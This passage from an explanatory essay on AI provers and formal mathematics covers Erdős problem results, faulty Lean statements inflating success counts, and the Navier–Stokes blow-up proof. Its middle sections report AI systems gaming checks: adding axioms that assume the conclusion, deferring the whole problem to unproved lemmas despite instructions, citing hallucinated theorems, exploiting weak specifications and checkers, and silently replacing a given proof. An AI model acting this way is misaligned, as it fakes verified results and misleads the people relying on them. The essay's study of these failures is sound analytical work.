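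Allowing complex values enlarges both spaces, so a result about the real spaces does not automatically carry over to the complex ones. The two versions of the problem were still close enough that a reader could easily have mistaken the first proof for a solution.

### Nine statements and seven problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues report resolving 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, but both numbers count formal statements. The repository splits some problems into parts and adds variants from the commentary on Bloom's website, so one problem can appear several times. Adamczewski and Bloom reexamined the nine statements and found that they belong to seven problems, four of which they regard as unambiguously resolved.

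| Problem | What the agent established | Adamczewski and Bloom's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 12(i) and 12(ii) | Certain sets restricted by a divisibility rule can be fairly dense | Still open, with two of three parts settled |
| 26 | A weaker variant, posed by Tenenbaum, is false | Resolved |
| 125 | A + B has lower density zero | Resolved |
| 138 | The gaps between van der Waerden numbers grow without limit | Still open, with only a variant settled |
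| 152 | In large Sidon sets, many sums have no neighboring sum | Resolved |
| 741(i) and 741(ii) | One statement about splitting a set, and one about gaps between sums | Marked solved, but part (i) needed interpretation |
| 846 | A certain kind of point set in the plane exists | Resolved |

The formal statements for Problem 12 were correct. The problem concerns infinite sets of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. Part (i) is whether such a set can have at least a fixed multiple of √N members up to N, for every large N. Part (ii) concerns sets with even more members, at least N^(1−ε) for any small ε. The agent built sets of both kinds, but any set of the second kind is also one of the first, so two of the nine successes amount to one. The third part, whether the sum of the members' reciprocals can be infinite, is still open.

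Tsoukalas and colleagues say the two settled parts had been open for 56 years. They also report that, after they shared the proofs, someone noticed that a minor change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would have answered both.

Even the summary of part (i) in their paper differs from the theorem. The bound holds "infinitely often" in the summary but for all sufficiently large N in the theorem. This mismatch is harmless because the formal result is stronger than its description.

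Problem 138 is about the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N for which every coloring of 1 to N in red and blue contains k equally spaced numbers of one color. The agent proved that W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k, so the differences between successive numbers grow without limit. The proof starts with a coloring of 1 to W(k) − 1 that has no k equally spaced numbers of one color, and colors k more numbers one at a time while avoiding k + 1 equally spaced numbers of one color. This can fail only if the next number would complete both a red sequence with some step r and a blue sequence with some step b, each of length k + 1. Both steps are less than k, because the k numbers already in each sequence must include one of the added numbers. The number r · b places before the new one is then in both sequences, so it would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible.

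Erdős asked this question in 1981, and the proof answers it, but it is not the main question of Problem 138. Tsoukalas and colleagues mark it as a variant in their list of results, but their headline count uses the word "problems" for variants and main questions alike.

In Problem 26, Erdős asked whether a set A always has a shift k for which almost all whole numbers are divisible by a + k for some a in A. Ruzsa had already answered no with a simple counterexample. Tenenbaum's variant asks only whether the share of such numbers can come as close to 1 as one likes. The agent built a set for which the share stays below 3/4 whatever the shift. This set is a counterexample to both claims, but only the answer to Tenenbaum's question is new.

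Adamczewski and Bloom's label "unambiguously resolved" is also a little generous for Problem 125, because the upper density version remains undecided. They treat lower density as the question for Problem 125, yet count an undecided reading against Problem 741. The difference is defensible, because the natural and lower density readings of Problem 125 have the same answer, while the natural and upper density readings of Problem 741(i) have opposite answers. A stricter reader could still exclude Problem 125 and count three problems as unambiguously resolved instead of four.

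Problem 846 raises no such doubts about meaning, and the agent answered the intended question. The problem concerns an infinite set of points in the plane in which, for some fixed ε > 0, every n points include at least εn with no three on a line. It asks whether the whole set must be a union of finitely many sets with no three points on a line. The agent's counterexample starts with an infinite network in which every two members are connected. It represents each connection by a point, placed so that three points lie on a line exactly when their connections form a triangle. Any n connections include at least n/2 that contain no triangle, so the required condition holds with ε = 1/2. But by a theorem of Ramsey, however the connections are divided into finitely many groups, some group contains a triangle, and hence three points on a line. An internal OpenAI model found the result independently.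 Commenters noted that it also follows from an argument by Reiher, Rödl and Sales, so the answer was closer to the existing literature than the problem's open status suggested.

The 353, like the nine, are statements rather than problems, so replacing nine by four does not give a corrected success rate of 4 in 353. Calculating a proper rate would require counting the separate problems behind the 353 statements and deciding how to count problems with several parts. The nine proofs are valid however the problems are counted.

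Adamczewski and Bloom avoid much of this difficulty in their benchmark by deciding in advance which question a solution must answer. Bloom selected problems for their interest and difficulty. When a problem was not well posed and allowed several questions, as with Problem 138, he chose the one that seemed to capture its spirit, usually the hardest. Fifty of the benchmark's 68 formal statements came from Formal Conjectures, and Bloom chose among the versions where there were several. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. Five AI models then had one attempt at each statement, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four solved none.

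## Why do faulty statements collect among the ones that get proved?

AlphaProof Nexus settled nine of the 353 statements it attempted, and those nine were not a random sample. A prover fails on most hard open problems, and it succeeds most easily when the formal statement is easier than the problem it is meant to express. A dropped condition or a misplaced bracket can turn a question that experts have failed to answer for decades into an easy one. A few faulty statements in a large collection can therefore make up a large share of the ones a prover settles.

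### A worked example with invented rates

Suppose that 5% of a collection of 353 statements are faulty, and that the prover can settle half of the faulty statements, by a proof or a disproof, but only 2.5% of the faithful ones. All three rates are invented. The table shows the expected results, along with those for a stronger prover that settles 25% of the faithful statements.

| | Weaker prover (2.5%) | Stronger prover (25%) |
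|---|---|---|
| Faulty statements settled | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Faithful statements settled | 8.4 | 83.8 |
| Faulty share of all successes | 51% | 10% |

Only one statement in 20 is faulty, yet about half of the weaker prover's successes concern faulty statements. In general, if e is the faulty share of the collection, a the share of faulty statements that the prover settles, and b the share of faithful ones, then the faulty share of its successes is

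ea / [ea + (1 − e)b].

The ratio of a to b matters most. For the weaker prover, a is 20 times b, which almost exactly offsets the 19-to-1 majority of faithful statements. For the stronger prover, a is only twice b. It still proves about nine faulty statements, but they are a small share of the much longer list of statements it proves.

The result also depends heavily on e, the faulty share of the collection. With the weaker prover, about 17% of the proved statements are faulty if e is 1%, and about three-quarters are if e is 14%.

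The 14% figure comes from the *Formal Conjectures* audit of 100 statements. Half of the 14 faulty statements were either too weak or impossible to prove, and these two kinds of error are the most likely sources of false successes on open questions. But the audit covered no open problems, and a false statement isn't always easy to refute. AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 statements in its test runs.

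### Evidence from real runs

Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof and other provers on the whole Formal Conjectures repository, and people inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs. According to *Formal Conjectures*, this inspection "primarily reveals misformalizations". The project treats this as a benefit because contributors can then fix the errors.

The effect also occurs without Lean. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe a run of Aletheia, an agent that writes proofs in ordinary prose, on 700 Erdős problems then marked as open. Aletheia's own checking step passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Human graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of them:

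| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

Aletheia solved 7% of the 700 problems under a wrong reading and 2% as intended, so almost four-fifths of its correct answers were to the wrong question. Many of those wrong questions were trivial. This ratio is worse than in the invented example, where the weaker prover's faulty and faithful successes each come to about 2.5% of the collection.

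Most of the wrong readings came from terms with several legitimate meanings. Nobody had given Aletheia the conventions of Bloom's website, so it confused two kinds of convolution, for example. A reviewed Lean statement would have fixed the meaning of such terms, so a run on a good repository should produce fewer wrong readings. Other errors came from the website or from Erdős's own papers, and a Lean version could easily have repeated them.

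A misstated problem can still be hard, so a long or clever proof is weak evidence that the statement is the right one. For Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial question that the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős. Feng and colleagues learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

### How to read a success count

Better provers have already raised the success rate on one collection. AlphaProof Nexus settled 44 (9%) of the 492 OEIS conjectures that Gemini had translated into Lean. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave the same Lean statements to general language models with simple tools. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them (30%) with a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random subset of 100 with a budget of $200 per conjecture.

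Suppose, again hypothetically, that 5% of the 492 statements are faulty, which is about 25. They could account for more than half of 44 successes but at most about a sixth of 147. A higher success rate therefore lowers the maximum share of successes that could be faulty. It doesn't show which successes are sound, though, and the later ones had less scrutiny. People reviewed all 44 of the AlphaProof Nexus results, while Adamczewski used the statements without further validation. At least 103 of Opus's 147 successes were not among those reviewed.

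Adamczewski expects some of the statements to be misformalized and considers these "likely to be easier to resolve" than correct ones. He argues that the benchmark can still compare models, because such errors are unlikely to favor one model strongly over another. That is reasonable for the ranking, but the models' percentage scores may be too high.

Even the clean record of the first 44 is a little uncertain. Adamczewski assumes the reviewers found no misformalizations. Tsoukalas and colleagues write that the agent proved 44 conjectures "that a manual review found to be correctly formalized and previously unproven". This could also mean that the agent proved more than 44 statements and the review removed the rest.

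A count of successes means little without the number of attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Suppose the invented rates for faulty statements hold, and a company announces ten proofs without saying how many statements it tried. If it tried 20, we would expect an average of 0.5 proofs of faulty statements. If it tried 400, we would expect ten, so every announced proof could be of a faulty statement.

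Reviewing every proved statement helps a great deal and takes much less work than reviewing the whole collection. But far more of the proved statements are faulty than the collection's overall error rate suggests. If reviewers miss one faulty statement in five, review lowers the share of faulty statements from 5% to about 1% in a random sample, and from 51% to about 17% among the weaker prover's successes.

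If a strong prover has tried and failed to prove a statement, the statement probably has no trivial shortcut. In Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark of 68 statements, four of the five models solved none. If several of the statements had been accidentally easy, these models would probably have solved some of them.

GPT-6 Astra's two successes there don't look like accidents either. One was a disproof of Problem 74, which concerns graphs that are almost two-colorable, meaning that any subgraph on n vertices can be made two-colorable by removing at most f(n) edges. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that such a graph could have infinite chromatic number however slowly f grows. ByteDance had earlier dropped the repository's version of this problem because of a known error, so another false alarm was quite possible. But Astra proved that three colors are always enough if f grows slowly enough.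 This is a strong result about the graphs that Erdős and his coauthors had in mind, and it is unlikely to have come from a loophole in the code. What a proof establishes about the intended objects is a better test than the money and time spent on it, which were $218 and 15 hours in this case.

### Do models seek out the gap?

This selection can happen without a prover looking for faulty statements. But a model that writes both the formal statement and its proof could make the proof easier by mistranslating the original statement. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether models do this.

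The language models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were tested on 303 logic problems in English. Each problem consists of premises and a conclusion, and the model has to decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The model writes the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then tries to prove the theorem or its negation. It also has to invent every predicate, because no library defines terms such as "works in the lab". This leaves more room for mistranslation than there is in most mathematics.

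Kim and colleagues count a translation error as "formalization gaming" only if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not. Their definition doesn't require evidence that the model intended to cheat.

In one-step generation, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together, under one of three prompts:

- **Baseline:** the model chose its own answer.
- **Directed:** the model had to prove a given answer or report failure. Each problem ran twice, once with "true" and once with "false".
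- **Nudged:** this was the directed prompt with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and without the worked example of reporting failure.

In two-stage generation, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. It then received this code, with instructions to supply the proof and change nothing else.

The researchers looked for three warning signs: a proof of a wrong answer, proofs of both "true" and "false" for the same problem, and changes to the code between the two stages. Claude Opus 4.5 then judged whether the flagged translations were faithful.

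In one-step generation, 87–99% of the outputs compiled, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. When a model couldn't find a proof, it usually reported the failure. Under the baseline prompt, the models answered "uncertain" in 27–43% of cases, and 94–98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct. When told which answer to prove, they reported failure in 40–76% of cases.

Of the 124 wrong-answer cases that Claude classified, 95 (77%) had faithful formalizations, so bad translation doesn't explain most of them. Some of the original problems were faulty. In one group, one premise states that James works in the lab and another implies that he doesn't. A faithful translation keeps the contradiction, so a model can prove both "true" and "false".

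The prompt seemed to matter. Under the nudged prompt, 17 of 49 wrong answers (35%) relied on unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of 75 (16%) under the other two prompts. These samples are small and come from two models released in 2025. The warning signs also can't detect an unfaithful translation that leads to the correct answer, so the finding doesn't demonstrate that the models translate honestly.

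### What the comparison caught and what it missed

The two models behaved differently in two-stage generation. GPT-5 added axioms to the locked code in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 additions the researchers analyzed, it assumed the conclusion. It tended to add axioms after failed proof attempts. The experiment may have encouraged this, because the model could not repair a poor translation in the second stage. A simple comparison of the two versions of the code exposed the new axioms. The tool comparator similarly checks a proof against a trusted statement.

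DeepSeek-R1 changed the locked code in only two cases. Its errors were in the original translation, so the two versions matched and comparing them did not reveal the errors. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Deriving the conclusion requires a rule connecting the place with the event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial".

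GPT-5 translated the same premise faithfully, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain" and flagged the axiom as illegitimate. The expected answer was "true", so scoring by answers alone would mark DeepSeek-R1 as correct despite its mistranslation and GPT-5 as wrong.

The AI judge missed this error by DeepSeek-R1 and another in one-step generation, where the model turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six such misses. This is the more worrying failure for a theorem whose formal statement an AI wrote, because there is no earlier trusted version to compare the statement with.

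Training can make the problem worse if it rewards only what the checker accepts. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained to write programs that meet formal specifications. One specification required only that the program return a nonnegative number, so a program that always returned the same constant passed. The model learned to exploit such weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) similarly reports that rewarding a model for Lean translations that compile led to degenerate shortcuts.

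### Shortcuts inside the proof

If people settle the statement in advance, a model can take shortcuts only in the proof, where Lean is much better at catching them. Tsoukalas and colleagues took a random sample of the problems that AlphaProof Nexus failed to solve and read the partial proofs that the system's AI raters had ranked highest for each.

The agent often moved the entire difficulty of the problem into one unproved lemma. For the Goldbach conjecture, for example, this would mean stating as a lemma that 2m is a sum of two primes for every whole number m above 1, leaving its proof as `sorry`, and deducing the conjecture in one line. This lemma restates the conjecture. The researchers explicitly told the agent not to do this, but it continued.

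For several problems, the agent instead relied on lemmas that it described as established results from the literature, again with `sorry` in place of a proof. People checked these results and found that they were hallucinated. A reader of a prose proof could easily accept a confident reference to a supposedly known theorem. Lean rejected both kinds of incomplete proof because they contained `sorry`, so catching them didn't require searching the literature or noticing that a lemma restated the problem.

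This protection depends on a sound checker. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reported in September 2026 that some AI agents had cheated on Lean tasks. They exploited a weak checker, not a mistranslated theorem.

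## What did the Lean proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up establish?

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. The announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), came with a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. Mathematicians soon disagreed about what OpenAI had achieved, partly because they were discussing different questions: whether the Lean statement matches the official problem, whether the official problem is the one experts cared about, and whether the Lean proof confirms the argument in the paper.

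### The official problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f and div u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is an external force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, so the equation is Newton's second law. The second equation prevents fluid from piling up anywhere. The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

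The official description, Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, dates from 2000. It lists four alternatives, and a proof of any one of them solves the problem:

| Alternative | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth starting flow has a smooth solution for all time |
| B | Periodic | None | The same as A |
| C | Unbounded | Allowed | For some smooth starting flow and smooth force, no smooth solution exists for all time |
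| D | Periodic | Allowed | The same as C |

"Smooth" means infinitely differentiable. In C, the force and all its derivatives must also decay faster than any inverse power of distance and time, and a solution counts only if its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

A proof of C leaves A open, because both statements may be true. A is false if some starting flow breaks down with no force. Such a flow would also prove C, since zero is a permitted force, so at least one of the two must be true. C is easier to prove than the opposite of A because the solver may also choose the force.

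### A vortex and the force that fits it

OpenAI's system proved C and D. For every positive viscosity, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a fluid flow that starts at rest and blows up at time 1. It chooses the flow and pressure first, then defines the force f as whatever is left over when both are inserted into the first equation. Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if f is defined this way. The hard part is finding a flow that blows up while f stays smooth, because the individual terms grow without limit and have to cancel almost perfectly.

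The flow is a vortex around a vertical axis. Fluid spirals inward and leaves along the axis, upward and downward. With time τ left before blow-up, the core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2−h), while the top speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. When τ falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times narrower and the top speed rises slightly more than tenfold. The core's kinetic energy still tends to zero, because its volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows.

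This vortex alone would need an infinite force at the ring where it joins the calmer fluid outside. OpenAI's system therefore added small oscillating pulses around the ring. The pulses grow by taking energy from the surrounding flow, and the momentum they carry on average cancels the infinite part of the force. Further corrections remove the remaining singular terms.

Proving alternative C, that no smooth solution exists, takes one more step. The paper proves that every smooth solution with bounded energy, the same force and the same initial data must agree with the constructed flow until time 1. Any such solution would therefore blow up too, so none exists for all time.

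OpenAI reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents produced the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started work. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

### Does the Lean statement match the official one?

Navier–Stokes is one of the easier Millennium problems to state in Lean because it needs little beyond derivatives and integrals, which Mathlib already has. Formal Conjectures includes Lean versions of all four alternatives. The documentation page for these versions, Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, shows that stating even this problem requires many small decisions.

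Alternative C says that no solution exists, so every extra condition in the definition of "solution" makes C easier to prove. If a mistake in that definition excluded every flow, C would follow at once, and Lean would accept a proof that used a fluid at rest with no force as its example.

The page displays the smoothness condition, for example, as `ContDiffOn ℝ (↑⊤)`, which means infinitely differentiable. In current versions of Mathlib, a bare `⊤` in the same place means real analytic. An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, so if it is zero throughout a ball, it is zero everywhere. If the Lean definition required solutions to be analytic but let the starting flow be merely smooth, one could choose a starting flow that moves in one region and is still everywhere else. No analytic solution could match that flow at time 0, so the Lean version of C would be true for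 a reason unrelated to blow-up.

Other choices in the definition matter only in edge cases. Lean assigns the derivative the junk value 0 wherever a function isn't differentiable, so a rough velocity field could count as incompressible. The definition excludes such fields by separately requiring the velocity to be smooth. The official equation also applies at time 0, where an ordinary derivative would depend on velocities before time 0, so Google DeepMind's version uses a one-sided derivative there.

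For the periodic problem, Google DeepMind also had to follow an erratum in the official description. The original text required the velocity to be periodic but omitted this requirement for the pressure. Suppose a force g(t) pushes all the fluid in the x₁ direction, which should speed it up. If the pressure can be g(t)·x₁, which isn't periodic, it cancels the push, and a fluid at rest is also a solution. The same force and starting flow then have two solutions. Without the condition on pressure, D would be harder to prove, because more flows would count as solutions and the proof would have to exclude them all.

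Earlier Lean versions of the problem had serious mistakes. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection separate from Formal Conjectures, once expressed the problem as a single statement that at least one of the four alternatives holds. That statement can be proved without any fluid dynamics, because at least one of A and C must be true, as explained above, even though it seems a natural way to express the prize problem. In April 2026 the maintainers closed a loophole that made the statement vacuous. They removed the combined statement in June, and again in September after it returned in July. The collection now lists the four alternatives separately.

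Lean users had warned about such errors before in the Lean community's chat. In March 2025, Kim Morrison pointed out that one version was an either-or claim about a `problem` that already contained the initial data, so it concerned one starting flow at a time. In January 2026, when somebody claimed a solution based on a Lean version of the problem, Tomas Skrivan looked up the formal statement and wrote that he thought it was wrong.

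OpenAI's Lean repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes its two main Navier–Stokes theorems as alternatives C and D and includes instructions for running comparator on them. Its introduction does not say who wrote or reviewed the Lean statements. People still have to confirm that Lean's statement is the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes.

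In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) checked parts of the Lean code for mistranslations and still accept that it shows the theorem to be correct. Coming from critics, this is some reassurance. However, the mismatches they describe are inside the proof, and their acceptance does not show how closely they examined the definitions in the final statement.

The paper's main theorem is also stronger than Alternative C, which requires only that for some starting flow and force, no smooth solution exists for all time. In the paper's theorem, the fluid starts at rest, the force acts only in a bounded region for a bounded time, and the speed becomes unbounded at time 1. A Lean proof of C does not by itself confirm these details. Anyone who needs them has to find a Lean theorem that includes them or rely on the written proof.

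### Is it the problem experts wanted solved?

Many specialists had in mind the unforced problem, in which no external force acts on the fluid. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the Clay problem settled but "the most important problem" still unsolved. For Silvestre, that problem is whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion alone.

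OpenAI gave alternatives A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. Howlett leaves this out when describing the AI system as finding and exploiting a loophole. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already spent years developing the approach through an external force, and had shown that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up under a rougher force. OpenAI's system found a way to keep the force smooth for Navier–Stokes.

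Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that the force can't be removed from OpenAI's construction if the flow keeps two features. The first is an inner core that is unchanged by any rotation about the axis. The second is a set of limits on how fast the rotational average of the flow and its derivatives can grow, with different rates along the axis and across it. A flow with both features doesn't blow up if the force is analytic, which covers the case without a force because zero is an analytic function.

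The argument starts from the known result that if the force is analytic in space, then so is the velocity at every moment before the possible blow-up. Rotating the whole flow about the axis and subtracting the original gives a difference that is zero inside the symmetric core. Since this difference is analytic, it must be zero everywhere, so the entire flow is symmetric. This rules out OpenAI's pulses, which vary around the ring. The rest of the proof shows that a symmetric flow within those growth limits stays bounded, even if its force is only twice differentiable with suitable bounds.

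This theorem shows that anyone who wants an unforced blow-up has to change OpenAI's construction substantially. Howlett goes further, concluding from it that the method "can never work" without a contrived force. But the theorem does not cover a flow whose core is only approximately symmetric, or one that grows at other rates, and it doesn't show that unforced flows never blow up.

Córdoba replies that real fluids are always subject to external forces, so including one makes sense. Fefferman's description mentions gravity as an example of f. But uniform gravity doesn't satisfy the conditions of C, because it doesn't fade with distance. In a fluid that fills all of space, pressure can also balance it exactly, so it has no effect on the velocity. A propeller stirring one part of the fluid is a better comparison, but OpenAI's force is unlike any ordinary propeller's, because its form was worked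 out from the flow it has to produce.

On the other hand, the force stays bounded while the fluid's speed grows without limit, so the force doesn't supply the infinite speed directly. According to OpenAI, an exponentially small force starts each pulse, and the surrounding flow then amplifies the pulse. The mathematics of how a fluid can concentrate its own motion is therefore still relevant to people interested only in the unforced equations.

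How special such forces are depends on how one measures the distance between forces. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) uses OpenAI's theorem to add a shrunken copy of the blow-up to another flow. If the copy is ten times smaller in each direction, its force is 1,000 times stronger at its peak but acts in 1/1,000 of the volume for 1/100 of the time, so its total over space and time is only 1/100 of the original. A force that causes blow-up can therefore be extremely close to one that doesn't under a measure that emphasizes this total, but far from it under one that emphasizes the peak. The paper finds that forces causing blow-up come arbitrarily close to every permitted force under the weaker measures, but not under those at or above a certain threshold.

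Fefferman deliberately allowed a force in C and D. He wrote in the official description that the four alternatives give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem. When OpenAI announced the result, he told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved" and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. His intent is therefore clearer than in the Erdős problems about density, where readers have to guess what the author meant. Fefferman meant to ask C, and experts who prefer A are saying that A is a more important question.

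### Does the Lean proof confirm the written proof?

Bastounis and colleagues raise a different objection. Their paper, from October 2026, argues that a Lean proof of a theorem can give no assurance about the written proof that came with it. They illustrate this with the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

and the claim that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but they deliberately give a bad proof of it. The proof says that −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so

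p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0,

because both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, as one can see at x = 0, where p is 1 but the product is −1. The second step is wrong too, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a correct proof based on the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), where (x − 1)² is never negative and x + 1 is nonnegative for x ≥ −1. Lean accepted the proof, but the model had replaced the original argument, so someone who saw only the result might think Lean had checked the original.

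Gui and colleagues found the same kind of silent repair in their tests. To succeed, the model has to depart from a written proof that contains a mistake. It may also depart from a correct proof because a different argument is easier. In a second example, Bastounis and colleagues gave the model a correct proof that diagonalizes a symmetric matrix. The Lean version skipped the diagonalization and rewrote the relevant quantity directly as a sum of squares.

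They found two such departures in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One is in Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which concerns smooth functions F of two periodic variables. An operator N takes the derivative of a function in the direction (√2 − 1, 1), and the lemma bounds the result of undoing N. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size that F and its derivatives up to order m reach. The two bounds, each with its own constant C, are:

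| Version | Bound |
|---|---|
| Paper | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ |
| Lean | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ |

The paper needs four more derivatives of F than it controls in the result, and the Lean proof needs five. F can be split into waves, each labeled by a pair of whole numbers k. Undoing N divides each wave by a number that can be small, but never smaller than a constant divided by 1 + |k|. This can enlarge the wave by a factor of about |k|, which accounts for one of the extra derivatives. The paper uses the other three to make the sum over all waves converge. About n waves have |k| close to n, so the sum behaves like n · 1/n³, or 1/n², added up over n, which is finite. The Lean proof uses four derivatives for this step, which is more than necessary.

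The Lean bound is weaker because it assumes more about F. The paper's argument for the sharper bound is sound and only a few lines long. The weaker bound doesn't weaken the final theorem, because F has derivatives of every order, so a fifth extra one is always available, and the kernel has checked that the rest of the Lean proof works with the Lean bound.

The other departure is in the step showing that no second solution exists. Let w be the difference between two supposed solutions. The proof measures w inside a large ball of radius R and lets R grow, aiming to show that w is zero. For this it needs a bound on the effect of pressure near the edge of the ball. Let A measure the gradient of w inside the ball and B the size of w itself. Up to a constant, the bounds are:

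| Version | Bound on the effect of pressure |
|---|---|
| Paper | [(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)] / R |
| Lean | (B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4) |

The last terms are the same, because dividing R^(−3/4) by R gives R^(−7/4). The others differ, and only the Lean version contains A. Bastounis and colleagues trace this to a different method. The paper cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operators, together with an inequality that bounds a function by its gradient and introduces A. It may avoid the cited theorem because that theorem is hard and would also have to be proved in Lean. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every time and the paper's holds at almost every time.

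Neither bound follows directly from the other, but both should suffice for this step. The paper also bounds B in terms of A. After that substitution, both versions grow roughly like A^(3/2)/R when A is large. Viscosity contributes an opposing term of order A², which is larger for large A, and the remainder tends to zero as R grows.

Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, the model that had formalized the proof, to help find these differences. Each query took just over three minutes, although the researchers had told the model in their prompts that they suspected a mistranslation. They describe checking the answers by hand as delicate and very time-consuming, and they expect to find more differences. They also prove a general theorem about how hard it is for a computer to resolve ambiguities in mathematical prose.

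They claim that OpenAI's written proof needs the same peer review as any other proof, not that it is wrong. That is right, but their suggestion that formalization may offer "no confidence" in the written argument seems too strong for this case. If Lean has proved a lemma with five extra derivatives instead of four, much less can be wrong with the written version than if nobody had checked it. The Lean proof also rules out the worst outcome, which is that the theorem itself is false.

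OpenAI says that the repository contains formalizations of the "results presented in" the papers, but doesn't claim that the Lean code follows the papers' arguments.

In later research, Constantin and colleagues needed to know that OpenAI's flow has a symmetric core and grows within certain limits. Alternative C includes neither fact, so they took both from the written proof, recorded where each one appears, and stated that they do not claim to have verified the construction. If the written proof were wrong about the core, their general theorem would still be true, but it might not apply to OpenAI's flow.

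Other mathematicians have begun to work through the written argument. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) rebuild the vortex more readably and explain its core with a new linear model. They call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original mathematics. The companion paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), deals with the pulses. Such rewriting can expose a gap in the written proof that the Lean version avoided without anyone noticing.

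## How is a statement checked when it rests on thousands of lines of definitions?

Unlike the Navier–Stokes problem, many theorems are about objects that Mathlib lacks. To state such a theorem in Lean, someone must first define those objects and any simpler ones they depend on. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a tower, with basic definitions at the bottom and the target theorem at the top.

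A reader who wants to know whether the statement is faithful has to look up every definition it mentions, then every definition those mention, stopping at ones they already trust, usually Mathlib's. Some of these definitions don't appear in the text of the statement. When the code contains `a * b`, for example, Lean determines which multiplication to use, and the reader has to find out which one that is. The reader can skip the lemmas and proofs, because the kernel has checked them and they don't affect what the statement means.

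The work of checking a statement therefore depends on the definitions it uses, however long its proof is. Four cases from autumn 2026 show how little the two have to do with each other:

| Theorem | Length of the Lean proof | Code outside Mathlib that the statement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million lines | None |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | None |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines |
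| Hodge conjecture | No proof | Over 10,000 lines |

The Hodge conjecture needs the most reading, even though there is no proof to check. The last two figures in the right-hand column come from Buzzard's November post on his Xena blog. They aren't quite comparable, because the 5,600 lines are only the relevant definitions, out of more than 250,000 lines that the file with the statement imports, while the figure for the Hodge conjecture may include supporting lemmas that a reader could skip.

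### Two theorems in one repository

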